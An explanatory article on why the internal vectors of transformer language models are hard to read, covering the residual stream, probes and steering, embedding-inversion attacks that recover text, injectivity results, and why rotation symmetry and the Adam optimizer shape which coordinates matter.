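# Why the vectors inside language models are hard to read

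## What are the vectors inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. It converts the text it receives into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, usually several hundred to several thousand long, and computes its prediction from them. At any given point in the network, these numbers must contain everything the model has extracted from the passage so far, because the later parts of the network receive nothing else. This can include the passage's language, its topic, whom "he" refers to, and which word probably comes next. Anyone with access to the model can print all the numbers, but finding out what they represent is much harder. Researchers in the field of interpretability are trying to do this.

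### From a sentence to a next-token score

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design published by Google researchers in 2017. In *Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*, Lee and Trott follow the unfinished sentence "John wants his bank to cash the" through a simplified transformer. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. If each of the seven words is one token, the model begins by looking up seven rows in the embedding matrix, a large table with a row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. In the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, each row has 4,096 numbers, and the seven rows then go through 32 layers.

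Each layer makes two additions to the vector at each position. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write them as two lines, which in simplified notation are:

x_mid = x_old + Attention(the vectors at this position and all earlier ones)

x_new = x_mid + FeedForward(x_mid)

Each layer adds something to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and its value at one position after one layer is an activation vector. The last activation vector at a position is therefore the token's original row plus everything the attention and feed-forward blocks have added to it.

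Attention is the only step that moves information from one position to another. Each layer contains several attention heads. At the position of "his", a head uses learned matrices (grids of numbers that turn one vector into another) to compare the vector there with the vector at each position so far, and computes a score for each. It converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, passes the vectors through another learned matrix, sums them in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the residual stream at "his". If "John" has a large weight, the vector at "his" now contains information from "John", so it can represent whom the pronoun refers to. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a longer list of values, the neurons, applies a simple non-linear function to each, and converts the result back to the original length.

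In models that generate text, attention carries information only from earlier words to later ones. Lee and Trott's diagram, which they warn shows a hypothetical model, attaches the note "financial institution" to the word "bank". But in a real model of this type, information from "cash" can't reach the vector at "bank", because "cash" comes later. It can reach only the vectors at "cash" and "the". Anyone looking for a piece of information inside a model therefore has to pick the right position as well as the right layer, and the right position may not be the word the information is about. Only the last position has access to the whole input, and the model makes its prediction from there.

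To make its prediction, the model uses one more table, the unembedding matrix, which has a column of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of the final vector and that token's column, which is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose the vector at "the" had only three numbers, (2, 1, 2), and the vocabulary only three tokens. If the column for "cheque" is (1, 0, 1), its score is 2×1 + 1×0 + 2×1 = 4. A column of (0, 1, 0) for "river" gives 1, and (−1, 0, 0) for "John" gives −2. The softmax function then raises the constant e to each score and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities of about 95%, 5% and 0.2%.

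So the network itself contains a way to interpret its vectors at the first and last layers. At the first layer, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the residual stream encodes little more than the identity of the current token. At the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts it into next-token scores. The network has no such key for the layers in between, which produce most of its vectors. Seven tokens and 32 layers make 224 activation vectors, or more than 900,000 numbers. In the largest version of GPT-3, with 96 layers and 12,288 numbers per vector, the same seven tokens produce over eight million.

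### Why one word has many vectors

Older systems such as Google's word2vec, from 2013, stored a single vector for each word, so one could in principle have compiled a dictionary of them. A transformer has a fixed vector for each token only in the embedding matrix. Lee and Trott compare "John picks up a magazine" with "Susan works for a magazine". The embedding matrix gives "magazine" the same vector in both sentences. Attention then adds information from "picks up" in one and from "works for" in the other, the feed-forward blocks respond to these different inputs, and the two vectors become less similar with every layer. They remain related, though. Lee and Trott note that models use more similar vectors for two neighbouring senses of a word, such as the magazine one holds and the magazine one works for, than for unrelated senses, such as a river bank and a financial bank. Still, a word that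 occurs in a thousand different contexts will generally have a thousand different activation vectors at the twentieth layer, and no list of words and their vectors could cover them.

### Angles, directions and interventions

Most methods for reading vectors use a few operations that can be shown with three-number vectors. Each number in the earlier example, (2, 1, 2), is a coordinate. The vector's length is the square root of 2² + 1² + 2², which is 3. The vector (1, 2, 2) also has length 3, and the dot product of the two is 2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2 = 8. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the cosine similarity, 8 / (3×3), or about 0.89. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

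A direction is a line through the space of possible vectors, conveniently written as a vector of length 1, such as (0.6, 0.8, 0). The dot product of this vector with (2, 1, 2) is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so (2, 1, 2) extends 2 units along that direction. This measurement combines the first two coordinates, and neither alone determines it.

Now suppose that vectors from French text reach about 2 units along this direction and vectors from other text about 0. Then "this is French" is a feature that the vectors encode, and (0.6, 0.8, 0) is its direction. Ferrando and colleagues define features as properties of the input that a person can interpret. Researchers also use the word for properties of the model's own state, such as a rhyme that the model has selected before outputting it. Real models seem to store far more features than they have coordinates by using directions that overlap slightly, an arrangement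 called superposition.

A measurement like this shows that the direction is correlated with French text, but not that the model uses the direction. To test that, researchers change the vector partway through a run and then run the remaining layers on the changed vector. In steering, they add a multiple of the direction and check whether the output becomes more French. For example, adding 3 units of (0.6, 0.8, 0) to (2, 1, 2) gives (3.8, 3.4, 2), which raises the dot product with the French direction from 2 to 5. In ablation, they remove the vector's component along the direction. Subtracting 2 units from the original vector leaves (0.8, −0.6, 2), whose dot product with the direction is 0. If the model still writes French as well as before, the direction probably had little effect, or another part of the network holds the same information.

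Some methods compress a vector into another form and then rebuild it from that form. Researchers score the rebuilt vectors by the variance explained. For example, the vectors (2, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 0) have an average of (1, 1, 1), and each lies at a squared distance of 2 from it, for a total of 4. If a method rebuilds them as (2, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0), the squared error is 1, so the variance explained is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. A perfect rebuild scores 1, and a method that always returns the average vector scores 0. The Alignment Forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports 0.7 for a system that describes the activation vectors of Qwen, an open model, in words and then rebuilds them from the description. The score measures only numerical error, so a method could score well and still lose something important that accounts for little of the variance.

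### Sentence embeddings

Many people first encounter vectors of this kind in a search tool or document database, where they are usually sentence embeddings. A sentence embedding is one vector that represents a whole text, so that a program can compare it with other texts. It comes from an embedding model, which is often a language model that engineers have trained further for this purpose.

There are two common ways to get from many positions to one vector. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) uses averaging. It lets attention run in both directions, takes the mean of the final vectors at all positions, passes it through one more learned matrix to get 768 numbers, and scales the result to length 1. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lets attention run only backwards, so only the last position has access to the full text. It therefore appends an end-of-text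 token and takes the last layer's vector at that position, which has 1,024, 2,560 or 4,096 numbers depending on the size of the model. The choice seems to make only a modest difference. *EmbeddingGemma* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025) compared averaging with three alternatives on a multilingual benchmark. Averaging had the highest mean score across task types, at 53.6, against 52.6 to 53.1 for the others.

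What sets these vectors apart is the training. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) already used the basic recipe: take a text, a second text that belongs with it and a third that doesn't, and adjust the network until the first lies closer to the second than to the third. Current models do the same on a large scale. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write about 150 million pairs, such as a query and a passage that fits it. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

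loss = −log [ e^(s/τ) / (e^(s/τ) + the sum of e^(s′/τ) over all mismatched texts) ]

where s is the cosine similarity of the matching pair, s′ that of a mismatched pair, and τ a constant that sets how sharply differences count. With τ at 0.1, a match at 0.8 and a single mismatch at 0.3, the loss is about 0.007. If the mismatch also stands at 0.8, the loss is 0.69, and training pushes the two apart. The formula depends only on the angles between embeddings. It contains no term for what an embedding's fifth or five-hundredth number should represent.

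People can therefore use a sentence embedding without knowing what information it contains. A search program, for example, only has to rank documents by their similarity to the query. Quanta Magazine compares embeddings to a map rather than a dictionary, because the position of "dog" shows that it is nearer to "cat" than to "chair" but doesn't define it. Distance is a less reliable guide to similarity for activation vectors, because ordinary language-model training rewards good next-token predictions and doesn't require vectors to lie close together when a person would call their contents similar. They often do, but researchers have to check each case.

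### What a printed vector looks like

Lee and Trott print part of the word2vec vector for "cat", which has 300 numbers. It begins and ends like this:

```
[0.0074, 0.0030, -0.0105, 0.0742, 0.0765, ..., 0.0002]
```

In its developer documentation OpenAI shows the start of a sentence embedding of 1,536 numbers:

```
[-0.006929, -0.005336, -0.0000455, -0.024048, ...]
```

The values are rounded here from up to eighteen decimal places. They are small, and some are positive and others negative. The third is nearly zero, but a reader cannot infer from this that some concept is absent from the text. Nothing in the upper list suggests an animal. An activation vector looks much the same but is often longer. Printed ten numbers to a line, one from the largest GPT-3 fills more than 1,200 lines, and it covers one token at one layer.

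The sample embedding in OpenAI's *Create embeddings* is simple enough to decode by eye. It has just three numbers, 0.267, 0.535 and 0.802, presented as the embedding of "Hello world". The numbers are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3, scaled to give the vector length 1, so they are almost certainly a made-up placeholder.

### What "reading" a vector could mean

People who disagree about whether these vectors are readable often mean different things by "reading" them. The most literal meaning is to see 0.0742 at coordinate 1,207 and know what it indicates about the text, as one knows what the second number in a pair of map coordinates indicates about a place. This would require each coordinate to have its own meaning that stays the same from text to text.

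Testing a vector for one property is much easier than reading everything it encodes. A researcher picks a question in advance (is this French? does "his" refer to John?), collects vectors for which the answer is known, and looks for a rule that predicts the answer from the vector. The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) describes a probe that takes the dot product of the vector with a learned list of weights and converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. With the weights (0.6, 0.8, 0), the toy vector (2, 1, 2) scores 2, which becomes a probability of 0.88 that the text is French. This can work even if no single coordinate means anything by itself. But the probe tests only for the property the researcher chose, and it would give the same 0.88 if the vector also encoded a hundred others.

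Describing the content means stating in words what the vector encodes, without choosing a question beforehand. A good description of the vector at "the" might be "This is an English sentence, a man wants something from his bank, and the next word is probably 'cheque'." Some methods instead return a list that a person then has to interpret, for example of vocabulary tokens (as the Jacobian lens does) or of features from a learned dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to write the description.

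The three tasks also differ in how to tell whether a reading is wrong. A claim about a coordinate fails if the coordinate takes a high value on unrelated text. Researchers can test a probe on labelled examples that were not in its training data. For full descriptions, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's account of its own work on them, concedes that nobody knows what a given activation vector really encodes, so nobody can check a description of it directly.

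## Is the meaning lost, or only hard to read?

Researchers trying to reconstruct a short text from a vector often recover it word for word, so much of the difficulty of reading vectors must come from how they store information rather than from lost information. But in some cases information really is lost, and even a perfectly recovered text doesn't explain what the model has inferred from it.

### Guessing and correcting

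Embedding inversion means reconstructing a text from its sentence embedding. Early attempts recovered little more than an unordered collection of likely words. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) recovered much more with a method called Vec2Text. They assume an attacker who has an embedding and can run the embedding model on any text, but can't see inside it.

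A language model trained on pairs of embeddings and texts first guesses the text from the target embedding. If the original is "John wants his bank to cash the cheque", the guess might be "John asked the bank about a cheque". The attacker embeds this guess and compares the result with the target embedding. A second language model then receives the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them, and writes a corrected text. The attacker embeds the new text and repeats the process, up to 50 times. Two texts very rarely share an embedding, so if a guess has exactly the target's embedding, the attacker can be almost certain that it is the original.

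Morris and colleagues tested this on 32-token passages from Wikipedia, which the open model GTR-base had turned into embeddings of 768 numbers. The first guess was never exactly right, but after 50 corrections the method recovered 40.6% of the texts exactly. When it kept several candidate texts at each round and continued with those whose embeddings were closest to the target, the rate rose to 92%.

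Length is the main limitation. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the same procedure exactly recovered 60.9% of texts of about 32 tokens but only 8% of texts of about 81 tokens. Longer texts have more chances for error, but that explains only part of the drop. If each token were equally likely to be correct at both lengths, the procedure would have recovered about 29% of the longer texts. It still recovered most of the words when it didn't recover the full text.

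A language model can also produce plausible text without much help from an embedding, so some of this success could be good guessing. Names are a better test, and Vec2Text recovered 89% of the full names in clinical notes where other researchers had inserted fake ones. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main results using the released models and also recovered some passwords from a leaked list with entries like "lamborghin1". General knowledge of English wouldn't supply these names and passwords, so the embeddings must contain some information about exact spelling as well as topic.

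### Embedding inversion in 2025 and 2026

Vec2Text needs a separate inverter, trained on millions of examples, for every embedding model. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) introduces ZSinvert, a method that removes this requirement. A general language model generates possible continuations of a text, and ZSinvert keeps the 30 partial texts whose embeddings are closest to the target. It then searches again among sentences similar to the best result. A correction model, which needs training only once, combines the candidates into a final text.

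ZSinvert recovers the gist more often than the wording. On 32-token passages, it scored between 50 and 60 out of 100 on token F1, a measure of word overlap, for four embedding models. From the embedding of an email about St. Lucie County, it produced a garbled sentence that still mentioned St. Lucie, printing and a picture making money. GPT-4 judged that over 80% of ZSinvert's reconstructions of emails from the energy company Enron leaked information, though this was a low bar because any leaked information counted.

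Other methods reduce the number of examples an attacker needs. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), ALGEN uses a small leaked sample of texts paired with their embeddings to learn a matrix that converts another model's embeddings into the attacker's embedding space. Zero2Text needs no leaked pairs, but the attacker must be able to query the embedding model.

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained Vec2Text inverters for two newer commercial models and, for comparison, GTR-base. Their texts were 60 to 80 characters long, about a dozen words. The table compares their results for general instructions with those from 2023.

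| Year | Embedding model | Text | Corrections | Exact recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GTR-base | 32 tokens | 50, several candidates | 92.0% |
| 2023 | text-embedding-ada-002 | about 32 tokens | 50, several candidates | 60.9% |
| 2023 | text-embedding-ada-002 | about 81 tokens | 50, several candidates | 8.0% |
| 2026 | text-embedding-3-small | 60–80 characters | up to 5, one candidate | 24.5% |
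| 2026 | mistral-embed | 60–80 characters | up to 5, one candidate | 18.5% |
| 2026 | GTR-base | 60–80 characters | up to 5, one candidate | 11.1% |

The lower rates in 2026 don't show that newer embeddings contain less. The rate for GTR-base fell from 92% to 11.1%, even though the model was the same in both years. The later study made far fewer corrections, kept only one candidate and used a different kind of text. The kind of text matters a great deal, as text-embedding-3-small reached 47.4% on health questions but only 9.8% on short pieces of code. Many health questions share an opening such as "What are the symptoms of", which a language model can guess easily. Elaasar and Lopes had no comparison without the embedding, so their results can't show how much of the text was recovered from the embedding and how much was guessed.

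### Why two prompts almost never share a vector

Sentence embeddings come from training that pushes the vectors of different texts apart. Ordinary language models have no such training, and some of their operations give the same output for different inputs. For example, layer normalisation subtracts a vector's average and divides by its standard deviation, so it turns both (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 4) into about (−1.22, 0, 1.22).

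Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, argue that whole prompts almost never collide in this way. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. A transformer isn't injective over all the vectors its layers could receive, but prompts produce only a tiny fraction of them. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes the same distinction and describes language models as invertible when restricted to real inputs.

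A toy model with two parameters, a and b, shows why two prompts are so unlikely to produce the same vector. Suppose its final vector is the single number 2a + b for one prompt and a + 3b for another. The two are equal only when a = 2b, which is a line on the plane of possible settings. A line has no area, so a random choice of a and b has probability 0 of being on it.

The proof extends this to real transformers in four steps:

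1. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their last-token vectors is a smooth function of the model's parameters, of a type that mathematicians call real-analytic. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like the line in the toy model.
2. It isn't zero everywhere, because some setting of the parameters separates the two prompts. If their last tokens differ, one can switch off the layers so that only the last token's own row and position remain. If they differ earlier, one can set an attention head to copy information from the first difference to the last position.
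3. A model's vocabulary and maximum prompt length are finite, so there are finitely many pairs of prompts. Their collision sets together still have no volume, and randomly chosen starting parameters almost surely miss them all.
4. A step of gradient descent, the standard training procedure, can stretch and bend the space of parameters. Except on another set with no volume, it doesn't flatten a region that has volume into one that has none. The trained model therefore almost surely misses the collision sets too.

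Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions directly. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and computer code, and compared the last-token vectors of every pair, about five billion pairs. They counted two vectors as a collision if the distance between them was below 0.000001, and found none in any of six models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.620 at the last. For a harder test on two models, they took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and added every token in the vocabulary to each, one at a time. This gave over 343 billion pairs per model, and none collided. The tests covered only a minute share of all possible prompts, so they support the proof but could not replace it.

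### Recovering a prompt token by token

If every prompt has its own vector, one could in principle recover a prompt from its vector by trying every possible prompt until one produced the same vector. For a 10-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this would take up to 50,000¹⁰ trials, or about 10⁴⁷.

SipIt, the recovery algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues, avoids this because attention carries information only forwards. The vector at the first position depends only on the first token, so at most 50,000 trials will identify that token. Once it is known, the vector at the second position depends on only one unknown token, which takes at most another 50,000 trials to find. Ten tokens therefore need at most 10 × 50,000 = 500,000 trials. SipIt also uses gradients, which indicate how a change in the input would change the vector, to try promising tokens first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens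 each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt, compared with over an hour for trying tokens in random order.

This shortcut requires the vectors at all positions of a layer. The proof implies that the last vector alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from that vector to future work. Their experiment shows that each vector identifies one new token when the earlier tokens are already known, which is a weaker result than the theorem.

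### Assumptions, rounding and noise

The theorem applies when the parameters start from a continuous random distribution and the operations inside the network are smooth. Someone could still deliberately build a model with collisions, for example by giving two tokens identical rows in the embedding matrix. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to every layer, but notes that the guarantee does not cover common training practices such as clipping large updates or calculating at low precision.

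The proof also assumes that every coordinate is a real number with unlimited decimal places, while a computer stores each one in a limited number of bits. A vector of 4,096 coordinates at 16 bits each has 65,536 bits. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 need only about 156 bits, far fewer than the vector has. But at about 4,200 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible vectors, so some prompts must share a vector. Nearly all possible prompts of that length would be gibberish, so collisions between ordinary texts could still be extremely rare.

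Von Strauss found no collisions among his sampled prompts at full precision or after rounding activation vectors to 8 bits per coordinate. Rounding to 4 bits, which leaves only 16 possible values per coordinate, produced a modest number of collisions, mostly in deeper layers. Rounding the model's parameters is different, because the model can still compute finely graded vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit parameters, and SipIt recovered every token in tests on two of them.

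Recovery gets harder when the noise is about as large as the gaps between candidates. Suppose the vectors for the two closest candidate tokens are 1 unit apart. If noise moves the observed vector by less than 0.5, the correct candidate is still the nearest, and SipIt is certain to find it. With more noise, another candidate may be nearer.

When a method can't recover text from a noisy sentence embedding, it is hard to tell whether the noise destroyed the information or only made that method fail. Morris and colleagues added random noise of about 0.01 to each coordinate of GTR-base embeddings, roughly a quarter of a typical coordinate's size. Search quality fell by only 2%, but Vec2Text, which reconstructs text from embeddings, scored only 13% of its original value for matching word sequences. Seputis and colleagues found that rounding embeddings to 8 bits also reduced recovery. But ZSinvert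 still works with noise of 0.01, so the gist must have survived. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attack that trains a network to remove the noise before recovering the text.

*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) reports an inverter that recovers 94% of short GPT-2 prompts from clean activation vectors and none under one kind of noise. But none of the 1,536 noise settings Bell tested kept the vectors even moderately useful for prediction while also giving moderate privacy against an attacker who adapts to the noise.

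### What averaging loses

Some ways of producing a vector lose information. Suppose a program represents a sentence by averaging fixed word vectors, such as those from word2vec. Let "dog" be (3, 0, 1), "bites" (0, 3, 2) and "man" (0, 3, 3). "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" then have the same average, (1, 2, 2), because the order in which vectors are added doesn't change their sum, so no method can recover who bit whom from this vector alone.

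EmbeddingGemma 2 also averages its vectors, but only after its attention layers have combined information across the sentence. Its vector for "dog" can differ depending on whether the dog bites or is bitten, and so can the average.

### Why search can fail with a single vector

A vector can also contain enough information to identify a text and still be inadequate for a particular use. Search programs score a document by the dot product of its embedding and the query's. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) examines which sets of documents such a program can rank highest.

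Suppose that for every possible set of k documents out of n, some query must score those k above all the others by a margin of at least 2γ. If all vectors have length 1, the number of coordinates d must satisfy

d ≥ ln(number of possible sets) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

Queries that select different sets of documents must be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them don't overlap. These balls must all fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ, which has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them, where d is the number of coordinates. With a million documents and a margin of 0.2, being able to select every possible set of 100 requires at least 425 coordinates, and every possible set of 1,000 requires at least 3,296. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 coordinates, and large search engines generally use fewer than 1,000.

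Weller and colleagues then built a dataset, LIMIT, from statements such as "Jon likes apples" and questions such as "Who likes apples?" Each question has two correct documents among 50,000. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the correct documents in their first 100 results. In a version with only 46 documents, the best embedding model placed fewer than 60% of the correct ones in its first two results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model given the full text of all 46, answered all 1,000 questions correctly.

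The theorem doesn't explain most of this failure. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the document and query vectors directly, without an embedding model, 12 coordinates were enough for the 46-document version. The real models used 1,024 to 4,096 coordinates and still failed. Training one of them on similar examples raised the share of correct documents in its first ten results from near zero to only 2.8%. These models apparently don't arrange their vectors in the way the task requires. Search results alone can't show whether a document's vector lacks the fact about apples or encodes it in a form that the dot product misses.

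### The input and what the model made of it

Suppose SipIt recovers "John wants his bank to cash the" from a model's vectors. Running this text through the model again would only produce the same vectors, so an analyst still wouldn't know whether they encode that the bank is a financial one, that "his" refers to John, or that "cheque" is a likely next word. A vector can also encode facts from the model's training that appear nowhere in the prompt. After "The capital of France is", for example, it may encode "Paris", but even a perfectly recovered prompt wouldn't show whether it does.

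The injectivity theorem can't settle these questions either, because it also holds for an untrained model with random parameters. Such a model has learned nothing about banks or pronouns, yet it almost surely gives every prompt its own vector.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, missing information is not the reason. In one sense this follows from their proof, because the vector determines the prompt and the prompt determines whether it is in French. But a unique serial number for every possible prompt would determine this too, and nobody would expect a small classifier to detect French from the serial number. A probe may fail because the model has never computed the property, even though someone with the full text could work it out.

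Bell's measurements also suggest that identifying a prompt and predicting the next token depend on partly different aspects of a vector. He compared the directions along which the vectors of different prompts differ with those along which a small change most affects the prediction. On a scale where 1 means the two coincide, five models scored between 0.33 and 0.77. A method that recovers the prompt may therefore rely on information that matters little to the model's next prediction. Systems that describe vectors in sentences have the same problem, since a description can be accurate merely because it repeats the input.

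## Why do the single numbers in a vector mean so little?

Training determines how a model's vectors lie relative to each other, but it mostly doesn't determine the axes used to measure them. Rotating all the vectors together changes every number but leaves the model working exactly as before. Trained models do favour some coordinates, for reasons not covered here, but even those rarely correspond to a single concept.

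### Turning every embedding by 45 degrees

Suppose an embedding model outputs only two numbers, and the first happens to measure how French a text is and the second how much it concerns banking. A French recipe gets (1, 0) and a French article about banks gets (0.6, 0.8). Now turn every embedding by 45 degrees, which replaces (x, y) with

((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2)

After the turn, the recipe is (0.71, 0.71) and the article is (−0.14, 0.99). Neither number measures French any more, and a high second number could come from French, banking or both. But the cosine similarity of the two texts is still 0.6, the same as before the turn (1×0.6 + 0×0.8).

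This holds for any number of coordinates. A rotation is a matrix R whose transpose Rᵀ reverses it, so RᵀR leaves every vector unchanged. The dot product of two rotated vectors is therefore (Ru)·(Rv) = u·(RᵀRv) = u·v. Cosine similarities are computed from dot products, so they don't change either. The usual training loss for embedding models contains only cosine similarities, so it is the same for the original embeddings and every rotated version, and minimizing it doesn't favor any of them. There are very many such versions, because 768 coordinates form 294,528 pairs and the vectors can be rotated by any angle in the plane of each pair.

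### Rotating a transformer

Ordinary language models aren't trained on cosine similarities, but a similar argument applies to their residual stream. Every attention head and feed-forward block reads the stream through a learned matrix and writes to it through another. This makes it possible to rotate the stream and cancel the rotation elsewhere:

1. Rotate every row of the embedding matrix and the output of every matrix that writes to the stream. The stream now contains Rh wherever it used to contain h.
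2. Replace every matrix W that reads from the stream with WRᵀ. Since WRᵀRh = Wh, the heads and neurons receive the same inputs as before.
3. Rotate the columns of the unembedding matrix, so that every token gets the same score as before.

For example, suppose the stream contains (3, 1) and a neuron reads it with the weights (2, −1). The neuron receives 3×2 − 1×1 = 5. If we turn both by 45 degrees, the stream becomes (1.41, 2.83), the weights become (2.12, 0.71), and the neuron still receives 5. Suppose the neuron then adds (0, 1) to the original stream, making it (3, 2). In the turned model it adds (−0.71, 0.71), making the stream (0.71, 3.54), which is (3, 2) turned by 45 degrees. A token with the column (1, 1) scores 5 in the original model, and it also scores 5 in the turned model, where its column is (0, 1.41).

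Normalisation complicates this slightly. Many models use RMSNorm, which rescales the vector to a standard length and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number, called a gain. A rotation doesn't change the vector's length, but the gains scale the coordinates by different amounts, so one has to fold them into the next matrix before rotating. For instance, gains of (2, 1) followed by weights of (2, −1) have the same effect as weights of (4, −1) without gains. Layer normalisation also subtracts the vector's average, and one can fold this subtraction into the neighbouring matrices too.

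Murphy and Brostow (2026) point out in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* that, without normalisation, one could stretch or skew the stream by any invertible matrix and compensate elsewhere in the model. With RMSNorm, only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling leave the model's function unchanged. What the model computes therefore fixes the angles between vectors but not their coordinates.

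If the axes are in effect random, a feature contributes on average about 1/√d of its size to each of a vector's d coordinates, or 1/64 in a model whose vectors have 4,096 coordinates. A feature such as "this is French" would then shift thousands of coordinates slightly, and each coordinate would combine small shifts from every feature present.

### Why trained models still favour some coordinates

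The rotation argument shows that the coordinates could be arbitrary, but it doesn't show that training leaves them that way. The researcher Tim Dettmers found that certain coordinates of the residual stream in large models reach values up to 20 times larger than those in any other coordinate. If the coordinates were arbitrary, large features should be spread over many of them.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Elhage, Lasenby and Olah of Anthropic looked for the cause. A privileged basis is a set of axes that differ measurably from randomly chosen ones. Their model had 200 million parameters and used vectors with 1,280 coordinates, and they counted any value above 6 or below −6 as an outlier. In a test on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, 20 to 60 coordinates produced outliers at a typical layer.

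The researchers also measured kurtosis, which needs no threshold. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the values' distances from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. A few extreme values raise it sharply. For example, a list of 49 ones, 49 minus ones, one 20 and one −20 has a kurtosis of about 40. The coordinates of a random direction in a large space look like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The model's activation vectors had a kurtosis far above 3, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

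Layer normalisation does not seem to cause the outliers, even though it treats coordinates separately. Elhage and colleagues trained a model whose normalisation used a single gain for all coordinates and did not subtract the average. The model performed just as well, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

Another possible cause was rounding. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might do better if it kept large and small features in separate coordinates. But when the researchers randomly rotated a finished model, the loss changed by less than it varies between training runs with different random starting values. They then trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. In the first, all layers shared one rotation, and the outliers vanished from the stream but remained in the coordinates the layers calculated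 in. In the second, each layer had its own rotation, and the outliers almost disappeared there too. Both models predicted text as well as the original, so transformers don't seem to need special coordinates.

This left Adam, the algorithm that updated the model's parameters during training. Plain gradient descent changes the parameters in proportion to the gradient. Adam divides each parameter's change by a running estimate of how large that parameter's gradients usually are, so on the first step all parameters move by the same amount. Suppose the first gradient for two parameters is (3, 1). Ignoring the minus sign in both updates, gradient descent moves along (3, 1) and Adam along (1, 1). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83), and Adam again moves along (1, 1). In the original coordinates that step is (1.41, 0), so Adam moves in a different direction only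 because the axes changed. Gradient descent would still move along (3, 1).

Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only tentatively, because they had reached that conclusion by ruling out other causes. In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus tested it directly on a model with 12 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with gradient descent, even though gradient descent took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence for a small model, though Caples and Neuhaus call it conclusive. They don't know how Adam's scaling produces the outliers. According to *When Flat Minima Fail* (2026), Park and colleagues (2025) also trace activation outliers to this scaling.

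The coordinates of future models may be less distinctive. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) lists 28 leading language models, and every one with a disclosed training algorithm used a variant of Adam or a newer method, Muon. Muon adjusts a whole matrix at once instead of scaling each parameter separately, as *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) explains, so rotating the coordinates rotates its steps in the same way. Kimi K2's developers used a version of Muon, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 as other models trained with it. But developers who use Muon typically still use Adam for embeddings and biases, and the evidence on outliers is mixed. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found that activation kurtosis, a measure of outliers, was lower with Muon than with Adam on four benchmarks but slightly higher on another.

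The directions that matter in a vector space don't have to line up with its coordinates. In a 2026 post, Guda describes the residual stream relative to the unembedding direction of the token the model is about to predict. Scrambling the directions that varied most between prompts, while leaving that one alone, changed the first token in 64% of outputs. Scrambling random directions left the output unchanged for about 23 tokens on average. But random directions also carry much less of the variation, so this comparison doesn't show that the other directions are organised around the predicted token's. And since that direction changes with the prediction, it can't give the coordinates a fixed meaning.

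### Outlier coordinates and cosine similarity

A single large coordinate can make cosine similarity almost useless for comparing activation vectors. The vectors (20, 1, 0) and (20, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.998, but it drops to 0 if the first coordinate is removed.

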